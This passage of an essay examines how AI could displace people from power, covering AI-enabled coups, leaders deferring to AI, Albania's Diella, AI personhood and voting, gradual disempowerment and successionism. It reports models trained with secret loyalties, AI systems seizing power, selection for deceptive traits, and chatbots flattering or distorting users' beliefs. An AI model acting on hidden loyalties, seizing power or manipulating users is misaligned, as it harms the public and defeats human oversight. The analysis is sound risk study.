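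This is good news for the rich democracies, but Norway is a limited test. About 70% of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and its soldiers, teachers and judges are all people. Norway has shown that a democracy can survive when its government becomes somewhat less dependent on citizens, but no country has yet tried to govern without depending on them at all.

AI also differs from oil in ways that could make the curse weaker or stronger. Companies can build rival AI models, unlike oil fields, and competition could pass most of the gains to customers and leave little profit to tax. But AI does not run out as oil does, so rulers would have less reason to educate their people for other work. Oil states also still need people for the army and civil service, and AI could eventually replace those people too.

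### A few people ruling through AI

AI could displace people from government in three ways: a few people could use it to rule, elected officials could stay in office but defer to it, or AI systems could hold power themselves.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three main ways AI could help a few people seize power. A president or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone inside an AI company could train a model with a secret loyalty, which the model might pass on to successors it helped build. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

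AI's ability to replace people matters because a coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI can do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

The same fact could also make coups harder. If a developer has reliably trained a model to refuse to help with a coup, every copy will refuse, and a ruler can't look for a more obedient one as he could among generals. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to set such rules openly and let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that several groups share access to the most powerful systems. Outside checks only work if people can find hidden loyalties, which is far harder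 than reading a developer's published rules.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores how a similar outcome could occur without anyone plotting it. He describes a "tail risk" (an unlikely but very severe outcome) in which AGI concentrates the global economy so much that democratic institutions break.

People who seized power through AI might not keep it. As a commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues, the plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the seizure and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI system with its own aims would then have an unusually good opportunity to take power itself. This should alarm anyone planning such a coup, but people who want power badly enough often take bad risks.

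### Elected leaders who defer to AI

AI could also displace politicians less visibly. Elections would continue and elected people would sign every decision, but AI would work out what those decisions should be. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is.

AI could displace people in government without any politician choosing to give up power. Suppose an official has an eight-hour day to review 200 decisions drafted by AI, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. The official could overrule the AI, but would need time to find a good reason and would take the blame if the AI turned out to be right. Approving the draft is therefore safer for the official's career, even when overruling it would be better for the public.

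Leaders have always relied on advisers, but a president can ask two economists who disagree, or dismiss a general who keeps getting things wrong. If the government, the opposition and the newspapers all consult the same model, they may not notice its mistakes or any bias its developer has given it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine are more hopeful. They suggest that AI could serve as a fair-minded adviser because it has no personal agenda, though that is true only if nobody with an agenda trained it.

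AI has already helped to write laws and rulings, with mixed results. In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it, Ramiro Rosário, revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The law was harmless, but his colleagues had voted without knowing where the text came from.

A Colombian judge used ChatGPT in a 2023 ruling on whether an insurer should cover an autistic child's treatment. In 2024, the country's Constitutional Court accepted the ruling because the judge had reached the decision before consulting ChatGPT, but it said that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings in which lawyers had noticed serious errors. The judges later explained that their staff had used AI to draft the rulings. A better system would make fewer errors, and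 people would probably check its work less carefully.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania gave an AI system a seat in the cabinet, at least in name. The government launched a chatbot called Diella in January 2025 to guide people through its online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

The legal arrangement was less radical, because the president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella, according to the Tirana Times, so a person still answers for what it does. A week after the announcement, Diella appeared on screens in parliament as a woman in traditional costume. According to DW, it told lawmakers, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

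In *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, Shehu (2026) reported in February that Diella was technically still a chatbot. An Albanian IT expert told Shehu there was no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. The actor Anila Bisha was suing for €1 million over the use of her face and voice for Diella. She said she had licensed them for one year, for use only on the services website, and had learned from television that Diella had been made a minister. The government rejects her claim.

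The agency that developed Diella, Albania's AI minister, has caused more trouble than the software. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, but by August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

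Rama still supports the idea. In September, he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported. In November, the government used a video of Diella to present a public purchasing reform, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

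So far, Diella has more clearly deprived an actor of control over her own image than replaced any minister. Even a version that actually judged tenders could not end corruption alone. If an official writes the conditions so that only a friend's company can meet them, an AI system that applies them correctly will choose that company.

### Legal rights for AI systems

AI systems could hold power themselves if they seized it or if people gave them legal rights. A legal person is anything that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies are legal persons, although they have no minds and cannot vote. An AI system could therefore become a legal person without being conscious, but this would not give it a vote.

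Property alone could give AI systems a great deal of political influence. An AI system that owned a successful business could pay for campaigns, lobbyists and lawsuits, and it would never have to retire. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends banning AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on company boards or serving as senior executives. Drago and Laine admit that this sounds silly now, but they want the rule in place before companies are tempted to give AI systems those positions.

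*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve US states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI consciousness or legal personhood, or contain related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such bills, which have drawn support from both parties. Tennessee's bill, which excludes AI from the legal meaning of "human being", "life" and "natural person", passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

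Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Its Republican sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood. It would also stop them from acting as a spouse, a manager or a property owner, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. In Kentucky, the Democrat Adrielle Camuel proposed a law in September that would stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

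Liability is a strong practical reason for such laws. Suppose a business with $1 million runs 100 AI agents. If one agent causes $1 million of damage, the victim can recover all of it. If each agent were a separate legal person with $10,000, the victim could recover only $10,000, and the other 99 agents could carry on. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper on this problem by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca notes that owners could create such entities at almost no cost. Many would run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once, and they could not cover one another's losses.

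The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls the bans premature and objects that they close the question permanently. A legislature can repeal its own laws, so "permanently" is too strong, but the article is right that a vote cannot settle whether a machine is conscious. Legislators have much better grounds for deciding who may own property, because the law creates legal personhood.

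Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, make the broadest case against AI personhood. They argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious because of how developers build them. They add that even if these systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because the systems increasingly work in swarms. A person is one continuous individual, but it is unclear which part of a swarm would hold the rights.

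### Votes for minds that can multiply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman have pointed out that even if some AI systems deserved political rights, giving each one a vote could let people gain votes by copying them. Democracies can give each adult one vote and leave people free to decide how many children to have because children take many years to grow up and often disagree with their parents. But anyone with enough computing power could copy a digital mind in minutes, and the copies would begin with identical opinions.

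If AI instances could vote, whoever could afford to run the most copies could decide an election. Suppose a town rejects a casino by 6,000 votes to 4,000. The casino's owner could start 2,001 copies of a model that would vote for the casino and win by 6,001 to 6,000. If each copy ran for an hour at a cost of $2, this would cost about $4,000. Overturning a margin of 5 million votes in a national election would cost about $10 million, far less than a modern American presidential campaign.

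The obvious fixes all have drawbacks:

- **One vote per model.** Owners could train thousands of slightly different models, and officials would have to decide how different two models must be.
- **One vote shared among all copies.** This removes the reward for copying. But two copies that had worked apart for ten years might have developed different views, and each would have only half a vote.
- **A fixed share for all AI systems.** Suppose AI has 10% of the vote and people split 52 to 48. The majority of people then holds 46.8% of the total and the minority 43.2%. If all the AI systems side with the minority, it wins with 53.2%.

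A waiting period would make it more expensive to gain votes by copying AI systems. If a copy had to run for 18 years at $2 an hour before it could vote, each vote would cost about $315,000. But the price of computing is falling quickly, and a patient owner might still find the investment worthwhile. Withholding votes from all AI systems is much simpler, but it would wrong any that really did have interests of their own.

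### Paying citizens from taxes on AI

A common remedy for lost wages is to tax AI and pay the money to citizens. As long as people buy most of what the economy produces, a government could replace taxes on wages with taxes on spending. If AI systems came to use most resources themselves, the government would have to tax the systems, their owners or their hardware directly.

Kulveit and colleagues object that supporting people with government payments could weaken them politically. A government has to worry about losing the taxes that workers pay, but people who live on its payments would depend on the government instead. If a ruler threatened to stop payments to the families of protesters, people with no wages to fall back on would find it very hard to protest.

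Many pensioners live largely on government payments and pay little tax, yet politicians are usually afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. A whole population without work would be less secure. Pensioners also have the support of working people, who expect to grow old and have parents to support, and the government needs those workers.

Giving people ownership would be better than giving them an allowance. If each citizen held shares in AI companies, the income would belong to them, and the government would still have to tax them. Drago and Laine suggest going further, with AI agents that each work for one person and rely on that person's knowledge and judgement. The agent would earn its owner an income, and the state would tax the owner rather than the agent. This would preserve the old relationship between taxpayers and governments, but only as long as the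 owner's contribution was worth something or the courts protected their property.

Drago and Laine also support a public fund that pays citizens directly and a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs. But they don't trust institutions alone to keep protecting people once the incentives are against it. A country that spends heavily on its citizens could fall behind a rival that spends the same money on AI. This pressure is real but need not be decisive, because rich countries already spend large sums on people who will never work again and still compete with countries that spend much less.

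Refusing to redistribute would not keep people independent either, because someone with neither a wage nor a dividend has even less power to resist a government than someone it pays. The main question is therefore how secure the payments are. Alaska's yearly dividend has been only partly secure. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the next year the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. The dividend survived, but the state's politicians still had to face voters who wanted it. A constitutional right to a share would be harder to cut, and citizens are in the best position to demand one while governments still need their work and taxes.

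## The argument that people could lose influence step by step

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic and cultural institutions, like governments, may treat people well partly because they need them. They conclude that people could lose control of their future through gradual disempowerment, even if no AI system ever tried to take it. In their view, many separate decisions to replace people with AI could have the same result as the sudden takeover that most earlier writing on AI risk describes.

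### The argument in six claims

In outline, Kulveit and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Large social systems, such as the economy, the state and culture, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on their side through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and also by supplying the labour and thought that the systems run on.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
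4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case, they may be unable to keep themselves alive.

The central idea is that people influence institutions by working in them. Suppose a hospital's managers want to sell patients operations they don't need. The managers need surgeons to operate, nurses to prepare the patients, and clerks to send the bills. Some will refuse, and one may call a journalist. This safeguard is easy to overlook because nobody designed it and it has always been there. If AI did all the work exactly as the managers asked, patients could still sue or go elsewhere, but nobody inside the hospital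 would tell them they had a reason to.

A hospital that charges for each operation already has an incentive to perform too many. If its managers told an AI system only to raise revenue, the system would probably find more ways to do so than the billing department does, and many of them would be legal. The fourth claim describes this kind of problem.

People could give up control in this way without anyone deciding that they should. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no stated goals, so it can lose control through a long series of local decisions, many of them sensible. For example, a bank might let AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes, and a ministry might let AI draft rules because it is faster.

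When Kulveit and colleagues posted their argument on LessWrong, one reader objected that companies and bureaucracies had been taking influence away from people long before AI. The reply was that these institutions have only been able to do what people were willing to carry out. That is a good answer, but it also means the first claim should be modest, since people have often done well out of institutions that made little effort to serve them.

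### Earlier versions

Parts of the argument appeared earlier in "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He warned that developers can most easily train AI towards results they can measure. A police force using AI, for example, might reduce reported crimes instead of actual crimes. As AI took over more decisions, the figures would look good while people slowly lost the ability to steer society. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano as arguing that a sudden loss of power is unlikely. A LessWrong reader rightly disputed that reading, because the essay also describes AI systems that seize power abruptly.

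In a 2020 research agenda, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*) listed the economic displacement of people among the social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely. In 2021, Critch described a fuller scenario in which companies automate their management and trade more and more with one another. For example, an automated mine sells to an automated steelworks that supplies a robot factory. In this scenario, people cannot tell whether the network of companies is harming them until they depend on it too heavily to stop it. The network eventually uses up things people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

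Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would work on AI systems much as it does on animals. Systems differ, and companies copy and build on the ones that give them the greatest advantage. Deceptive or selfish traits could therefore spread if they helped a system succeed, even if no developer wanted them.

Kulveit and colleagues put much more weight on culture and the state than these earlier writers did, and their argument depends less on AI being badly designed. They argue that people could lose influence even if every system did what the company or government using it wanted.

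### How culture could turn against people

Culture here means everything people copy from one another, including songs, manners, moral rules and ideas about what makes a good life. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as an evolutionary process that nobody directs. Some ideas spread because they are true or useful, and others because they are catchy.

This process has mostly stayed compatible with human life because ideas could survive only if living people held them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful today. Most harmful ideas are less extreme, but a society whose beliefs left its members too sick or quarrelsome to work would tend to lose ground to its neighbours. If AI did the work, a society could adopt ideas that ruined its members and still grow richer. Even a critical set of notes on the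 Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, calls this "a great point".

AI could also take over much of the process, which would speed it up. It can write the songs and sermons, choose which ones each person sees, and discuss them afterwards as a friend or partner. A preacher might try out fifty sermons in a year, while an AI system could test thousands of versions in a day and keep whichever held people's attention longest. The weak effect of the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment is therefore only partly reassuring. That chatbot pushed one opinion for eight weeks, whereas this process would run for years and keep whatever worked, without anyone needing to plan the result.

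The critic on the Alignment Forum replies that people would still choose what to watch and read. If some AI content harmed its audience, others would see those people doing badly and copy people who were flourishing instead. This copying should work reasonably well against harms that are easy to see, such as gambling debts. It will work less well if people enjoy what harms them and neither they nor their friends notice the damage.

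There is some evidence that this happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

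Such conversations appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who submitted ratings. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could not see what users did next. The ratings are still worrying, since developers have long used human feedback to train their models. A company that gave users what they rated highly could unintentionally make the problem worse.

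### Why one system may not correct another

People usually rely on one institution to repair the damage done by another. If companies replace too many workers, voters can elect a government that taxes or restrains them. If the government fails, newspapers and protesters can pressure it. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken all these remedies together. Companies that profit from replacing people would use some of the money to influence laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws would let them replace more people and earn more.

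A simple calculation illustrates how much depends on the strength of these effects. Suppose some change costs people 10 points of influence on an imaginary scale of 100, and every loss leads to a further loss 60% as large. People then lose 10 points, then 6, then 3.6, and so on:

total loss = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25 points

People would suffer a serious setback if each loss of influence led to another 60% as large, and they would eventually have no influence left if each further loss were at least as large as the one before. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect further losses, but nobody knows how large they would be.

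*Memetic Capture* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the spiral starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it states that social media algorithms have already shifted election results, citing a work from 2014. This is weak support for such a large claim. The spiral could just as easily start in the economy, where companies already have clear reasons to replace people.

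### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people lose a share of their influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they lose the means to live. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's total income only tripled, people could live much better than before, but they would receive 3% of all income. Whoever controlled the rest could outspend them 32 to 1 on anything from election advertising to the use of a river. Their disempowerment would become absolute if families could not buy food because automated companies had outbid them for the farmland, or if an automated security force stopped them from leaving their district. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the extreme case to "cattle in an industrial farm".

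If the economy grew a hundredfold, the cost of feeding everyone would be a poor reason to let people starve. One participant in the LessWrong discussion put that cost at about 1% of world output. That looks low, since farming alone accounts for about 4%, but even 4% of today's output would be only 0.04% after hundredfold growth. The danger, as with government payments to citizens, is that people who had lost their influence could do little if the support stopped, so relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment.

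The loss might also be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. People might keep their formal authority even then. For example, a parliament could still have the legal right to switch off the AI that runs the power grid but no longer be able to find engineers who can run the grid without it.

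### Whether loyal AI would be enough

Several critics think the argument fails if developers learn to build AI that reliably does what its user wants. People with a capable and truthful AI adviser could ask where events were heading and, if it warned that they were about to lose control, ask how to prevent it. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* asks why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves be pushed aside while their own AI advisers were telling them what was happening.

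In the LessWrong discussion, Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions, rarely individuals, develop and deploy AI. A ministry's AI would serve the ministry, and it might refuse to help a citizen who asked how to cut the ministry's powers.

Good advice may also be of little use to someone who can't act on it alone. Suppose ten shipping companies receive accurate warnings that replacing their last human managers will eventually leave nobody in control of the industry, but also that any company will go bankrupt if it alone keeps its managers. They need an agreement that includes nearly all of them. One author conceded on LessWrong that loyal AI might be enough, but thought it would depend on how much people had to give up to cooperate. If they had to give up a lot, they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

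The critics expect cooperation to be fairly easy because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. But *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also tries to make the best case for the other side, which includes a serious obstacle to cooperation. Before one country could trust another's AI to keep a promise, its own AI would have to inspect the other system's training data and code, and the other country would not admit an inspector it could not check.

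Truthful advisers might also be hard to find. People may prefer AI that flatters them, as the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest, and companies may prefer to sell AI that doesn't criticise AI companies. An adviser could do harm even if it had no power to act. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI system that only gives advice but is optimising for something other than its user's interests, and analyses how this erodes the user's power.

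Loyal AI would make gradual disempowerment much less likely, especially for people powerful enough to act on a warning. It would help everyone else less. For example, an excellent AI adviser could explain to call-centre workers why their jobs were disappearing, but they would still have little power to prevent it.

### Whether owners of capital would keep control

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if people stop earning wages, that income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems don't need wages. Even if they could earn them, competition would drive their pay down to the cost of running them, because anyone with spare chips could run more copies. Governments could also tax whatever the systems earned. A small group of people would therefore become extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole would still be in control.

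Kulveit and colleagues doubt that legal ownership amounts to control. One of them admitted having very little idea what their own shares were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies. A critic replied that shareholders get the profits anyway. They usually do today, but the gap between owning and controlling a company could widen as fewer people can follow its decisions. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* considers an extreme case in which people have to use AI to compete at all, and the AI directs more than 99% of the gains towards its own aims.

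Owners who insisted on staying in control might also fall behind owners who didn't. The two sides on LessWrong disagreed about whether the cost of staying in control would be paid once or every year. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The first lets its AI systems do as they like, and the second keeps control of its own. If control costs the second group 10% of its wealth once, and both groups then grow equally fast, it will always hold about 47% of the total. But if control slows its growth from 20% a year to 15%, then

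second group's share after t years = 1 ÷ (1 + (1.20 ÷ 1.15)^t)

The second group's share falls to 30% after 20 years, 11% after 50 and 1.4% after 100. By then the group would be more than a million times richer than at the start, yet have almost no influence.

It is hard to say which case is more realistic. Reviewing AI decisions takes time every year, which favours the pessimists, but AI could also speed up the reviews, and a law could require everyone to do them. The critics' prediction that power will end up with a few people is better supported than Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that nobody will keep any. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people want, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from badly aligned AI. But most people own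 little capital, and they would lose their influence whether a few people kept power or nobody did.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these scenarios hardly react to what is happening to them. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risk worse. Feedback can also slow a process, as a thermostat does. In the earlier calculation, each further loss was 60% as large as the one before, and the total was 25 points. If people resisted strongly enough to halve that percentage to 30%, the total would be about 14 points.

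New technology has often provoked this kind of resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to sabotage AI training data, and American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers who now stand to lose their jobs are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and radicals who oppose it.

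He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The process could go a long way in one country and stall in another. The European Union has strong labour protections and stricter rules for AI, and China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy it. The United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures.

Jedlička calls his alternative a "social singularity", a point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change society enough to redirect AI's development before the technology arrives. A warning could then help prevent the outcome it describes. The campaigns that followed the 2023 letter are weak evidence for this, because they attracted a lot of support without slowing the companies.

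He credits the scenarios he criticises with bringing economics, politics and culture into a debate that had been mostly about technology, and he accepts that some paths could end in the disempowerment they describe. The Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and he thinks today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also concedes that a government that crushed a revolt might entrench the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

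Jedlička is right that the process would probably be far less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But conflict protects people only if they can win it, and a writers' strike would lose its leverage once AI could write the shows. Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt and expect automated security forces to contain it, though Jedlička thinks they give it too little attention. His argument is therefore most reassuring about the early stages, when employers and armies still depend on people.

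### A collapse instead of a slow decline

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a different gradual account, an accumulative catastrophe in which many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Researchers normally class these harms as ethical or social problems and study them separately from threats to humanity's survival. Writers on existential risk usually imagine a decisive catastrophe instead, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

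Her main scenario, which Jedlička summarises, combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and falling trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Each makes society less able to cope with the others, until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a cyberattack on a few banks that might otherwise do little lasting damage could cause a run on every bank if people have stopped believing that any announcement is genuine.

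In Kasirzadeh's account, society grows fragile and then breaks, while in the one by Kulveit and colleagues, it could keep working efficiently as it stopped serving people. A government that watched for more frequent accidents and falling trust might catch the process Kasirzadeh describes but miss gradual disempowerment, during which output and even living standards could rise for years. Jedlička objects that both accounts leave out people who fight back.

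### How to tell whether it is happening

A slow process should give people time to respond, and *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is clearer and better AI can help. Waiting only works if people notice the problem while they can still act on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority, and that researchers still need a formal definition of these losses.

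Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each system:

- **Economy:** AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** the share of popular content that comes mainly from AI, and how common and how close people's relationships with AI are.
- **Government:** AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, and the complexity of new laws, since people can't influence laws they don't understand.

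They also want researchers to look for cases in which human authority has become ceremonial.

Many of these figures would be hard to interpret. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, a programmer who lets AI write all the code may have more control over the result than before. The post suggests testing whether people who supervise AI are rubber-stamping its decisions. An agency could slip 100 bad decisions into the pile that an official reviews. The reviews would be worth something if the official caught 95 of them, but a formality if the official caught only 5. One commenter warned that such tests would mostly reveal the kinds of mistake the testers had thought of. They would also miss officials who notice a problem but keep quiet for fear of the consequences.

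In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that no widely accepted measures of this erosion exist. They propose tracking "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members are enough, and there are ten such groups of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten groups consists entirely of people, though every group still includes at least one person. If AI takes a third seat, the three systems can outvote the two remaining people.

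People can also lose influence while keeping every seat, if AI chooses the options they vote on. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. If an AI system cuts 50 proposals to 2 before the committee meets, counting seats won't show how much it has decided. In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single smallest coalition decides everything. That coalition could be one human dictator or one AI system, so anyone using the model would have to check who is in it as well as how large it is.

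Researchers have only begun to apply such measures. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to collect indicators for the economy, culture and other parts of society. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, had far more data, but they studied individual conversations rather than people's influence over institutions. They suggest that the two are linked because teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If the people in those teams mostly accept what the AI proposes, important work may stop reflecting human values while people still appear to be doing it.

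Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations check whether they could take decisions back from AI. A tax office could switch off its AI system for a week each year and see whether staff could still assess tax returns.

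## Whether being replaced would be bad

Kulveit and colleagues assume that people should want to keep control of their future, and FLI plainly expects the answer "no" to its question about building nonhuman minds. A small group of researchers and writers, often called successionists, would answer "yes". They think people should welcome AI as humanity's successor. Ginevra Lily Davis writes in "The Silicon Man" that "man evolved to mine the silicon" (quoted in Teslo 2026, *Handing over humanity*). Elon Musk, who signed FLI's letter, posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", according to Torres (2026) in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.

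Successionists mostly rely on three premises: that intelligence or experience matters regardless of whether it runs on cells or chips, that every generation gives way to another, and that resisting replacement is either futile or prejudiced.

### Minds that run on chips

The roboticist Hans Moravec defended the first premise in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, arguing that a person is a pattern of activity that the body merely supports. In his thought experiment, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who is awake. The surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that simulates it, and gives the patient a button that switches between the tissue and the simulation. When the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end, the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Moravec concluded that the patient had survived.

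Even if Moravec is right about the patient, his argument covers only machines that reproduce the workings of a particular brain. Developers instead train language models to predict text, so a model could write movingly about grief without feeling anything. Scientists disagree about whether any program could have experiences. Some theories tie consciousness to what a system computes, while integrated information theory ties it to physical structure and implies that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose legal personhood for AI, think current systems are unlikely to be conscious.

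Replacing people with AI systems in the mistaken belief that those systems have experiences would be very bad. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI systems have experiences should think there is a 70% chance that replacing everyone would produce such a world, a risk that keeping people alongside AI avoids.

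Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, puts more weight on intelligence than on experience. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the history of the universe as a series of great stages, from dust to stars, from planets to life, and now from life to designed beings. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, but Sutton expects designers to understand the minds they build and therefore be able to improve them.

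This view doesn't describe today's AI very well, since developers only partly understand how the models they train work. It also leaves out who would benefit. A universe full of brilliant machines that felt nothing would have no one in it to appreciate what they did.

### Whether AI systems are our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that future human-level AI systems will be "literally our descendants". He reasons that natural selection works on anything that passes on its features, and that for at least ten thousand years people have passed on most of their behaviour through culture rather than DNA. Developers are now giving AI systems much of that culture, including humour, friendship, law and democracy, and those systems will pass it on to the ones they build. Selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even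 strange ones, so Hanson considers fighting our AI descendants an evolutionary mistake.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson defends the word by defining it very broadly. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, those are technically descendants too, as are novels and computer viruses. He thinks the descendants most worth helping are those that inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread. He expects advanced AI to fit this description well. But AI that displaced our children and grandchildren would harm our other descendants, so it would fail one of Hanson's conditions.

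One reader replied that a broader definition gives nobody a reason to care about what it newly includes. That seems right. Natural selection is also a poor moral guide, since it has favoured male lions that kill their rivals' cubs.

Children also replace their parents in a way that AI would not. Most parents choose to have children, spend years raising them and then live alongside them for decades. The old support the young and later depend on them, which gives each side reasons to treat the other well. Nearly every community has children, but only a few companies build leading AI models, and they can train one in months. A family whose language has little written text contributes almost nothing to what a model learns. If AI replaced that family, it would mostly carry on other people's culture.

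Patel argued that kinship does not make a successor safe. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about giving it power. Good parents teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but don't plan their whole lives, and he suggested treating AI the same way. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but noted that parents manage to educate their children anyway.

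### Inevitability and prejudice

Sutton told Patel that succession was inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or shared view settles how humanity should run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

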